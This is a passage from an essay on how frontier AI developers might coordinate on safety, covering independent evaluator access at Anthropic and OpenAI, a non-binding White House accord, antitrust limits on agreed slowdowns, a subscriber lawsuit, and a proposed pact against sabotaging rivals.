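Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk supported Amodei but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a large qualification, because a developer could still use its best unreleased models to get further ahead.

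Of these measures, admitting evaluators comes closest to being hard to fake. Any developer that admits them risks leaking trade secrets, but a dishonest one also risks being exposed. By contrast, a company could spend any amount on safety conferences without revealing whether it was honest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work as an outside evaluator. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information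 or the design of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one part of a risk report. A middle level of access would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they could dispute in public.

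Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to an earlier Reuters report cited by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Experts also worry about the companies choosing their own evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it holds no shares in the company, as Anthropic requires.

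OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. But he argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which made Mowshowitz suspect that the company was retreating to an easier promise. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards fulfilling Altman's stronger pledge.

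President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company) had signed that accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The accord brought more companies into a common promise than Amodei had, but the promise is vaguer, and a company can satisfy it with much less access.

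These evaluators would probably find some kinds of sabotage against rivals easier to catch than others. They might well have noticed something like the hidden limits on Fable 5, which involved classifiers and model changes that many of Anthropic's staff must have known about. Without customer data, though, they would struggle to discover that one customer was getting worse answers than the rest, and they would be even less likely to notice a few people corrupting a rival's dataset from a rented server. They assess how dangerous a developer's own models are, so a clean report is weak evidence of how the developer treats competitors. It might still reassure a rival that was tempted to sabotage the project because it thought the work was reckless.

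Developers can also influence one another without making promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's good practices had attracted them. He claims that after a few recruits did this, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He calls the general idea a race to the top. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that recruits might name whatever practice they thought Anthropic wanted to hear about. His larger objection was that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that its standards are far too low even if everyone adopts them.

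### When does an agreement on restraint break the law?

Competitors who agree to hold back risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids them to limit competition at their customers' expense. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

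Felstead's Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as a hard case. Developers would tell one another when a model had failed a safety test, then all stop building models of that kind until they had adequate safeguards. He thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available. But an agreement to produce less is a classic antitrust violation, because it usually leaves customers with fewer or more expensive products.

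OpenAI's charter has a similar difficulty. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it wouldn't cover a decision OpenAI made alone to stop competing with a rival. But helping the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details case by case. If the two companies did so, a court might treat the result as an agreement to keep a product off the market.

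Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter a cautious company. Felstead describes several ways to reduce that fear:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. It now excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they reduced a demonstrable risk, lasted for a limited time and were open to review.
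- Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about AI dangers, modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The commission's present chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing them.
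- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopt it, although this takes more work.

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start giving people confidence in its safety work.

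### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. According to ABC News, they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

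Public approval of an essay looks like weak evidence of a binding deal. Musk doubted that research would slow, the companies named no limit that each would observe, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months later. But competitors rarely write down their illegal agreements, and a court could disagree if private messages showed that the executives had agreed to something more definite.

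Early in the case, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and rely on an arbitration clause. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had made an illegal agreement.

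Developers also face legal pressure to stop developing advanced AI. On 12 November, several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze this work at five companies, including all four that subscribers are suing for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The nonprofits argue that the companies can't realistically prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

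### Does cooperation protect the leaders?

Sceptics suspect that companies calling for restraint want to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was already winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company may gain from a slowdown even if its fears are sincere, because its rivals would have less chance of catching up. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

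Amodei's defenders can reply that his first step binds only Anthropic and gives outsiders more power to criticise the company. He also asked for government involvement from the start. In his November essay, he proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz describes as a minimum, and opposed broad preemption (federal rules that would override state laws). A company that wanted only a private cartel would have little reason to invite legislators and inspectors.

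This reply answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of self-interest. Large companies can support regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Felstead would address part of the problem by making any permitted pause temporary and reviewable, and he doesn't want to exempt AI developers from antitrust scrutiny in general. Someone other than the leading companies would still have to decide when a danger was serious enough to justify a pause.

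### Why a ban on sabotage is easier to defend

An agreement not to sabotage one another would avoid most of these difficulties. Unlike a slowdown, it wouldn't limit what developers offer their customers. Customers would benefit because fewer products would be damaged and developers could spend less on defending themselves. Much sabotage is already illegal, and a promise not to break into one another's computers hardly restrains lawful competition. A court would therefore have good grounds to apply the rule of reason and approve a narrow agreement, even if Congress didn't change the law.

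The ban also helps the leaders less than a slowdown would. A slowdown can preserve their lead, but a small developer that depends on a larger rival's model has more to gain than the rival does from a rule against silent degradation.

The agreement could still become unlawful if its members defined sabotage too broadly. Hiring a competitor's engineers hurts the competitor, so leading developers might be tempted to count it as sabotage. But American authorities treat agreements between employers not to hire one another's staff as illegal when they aren't part of a legitimate collaboration, because such agreements hold down wages. A promise not to undercut one another's prices would be price fixing, whatever the companies called it.

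Enforcement needs similar care. Members might want to check for sabotage by seeing one another's customer lists or release plans, but sharing these could help them avoid competing. They could instead give this information to an independent evaluator, which would report only whether somebody had broken the rule. Punishing offenders jointly is riskier still. A supplier acting alone is usually free to stop serving a company it distrusts, but suppliers that agree to do so together may be organising an illegal boycott, particularly if the company turns out to be innocent.

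Developers could avoid most of this risk by making their promises separately. If each published its own promise not to sabotage rivals or secretly degrade their service, without making it conditional on anyone else's, there would be no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. A company that broke a public promise to its customers might also face a claim for deceiving them, so breaking the promise would carry a legal risk that breaking OpenAI's charter does not.
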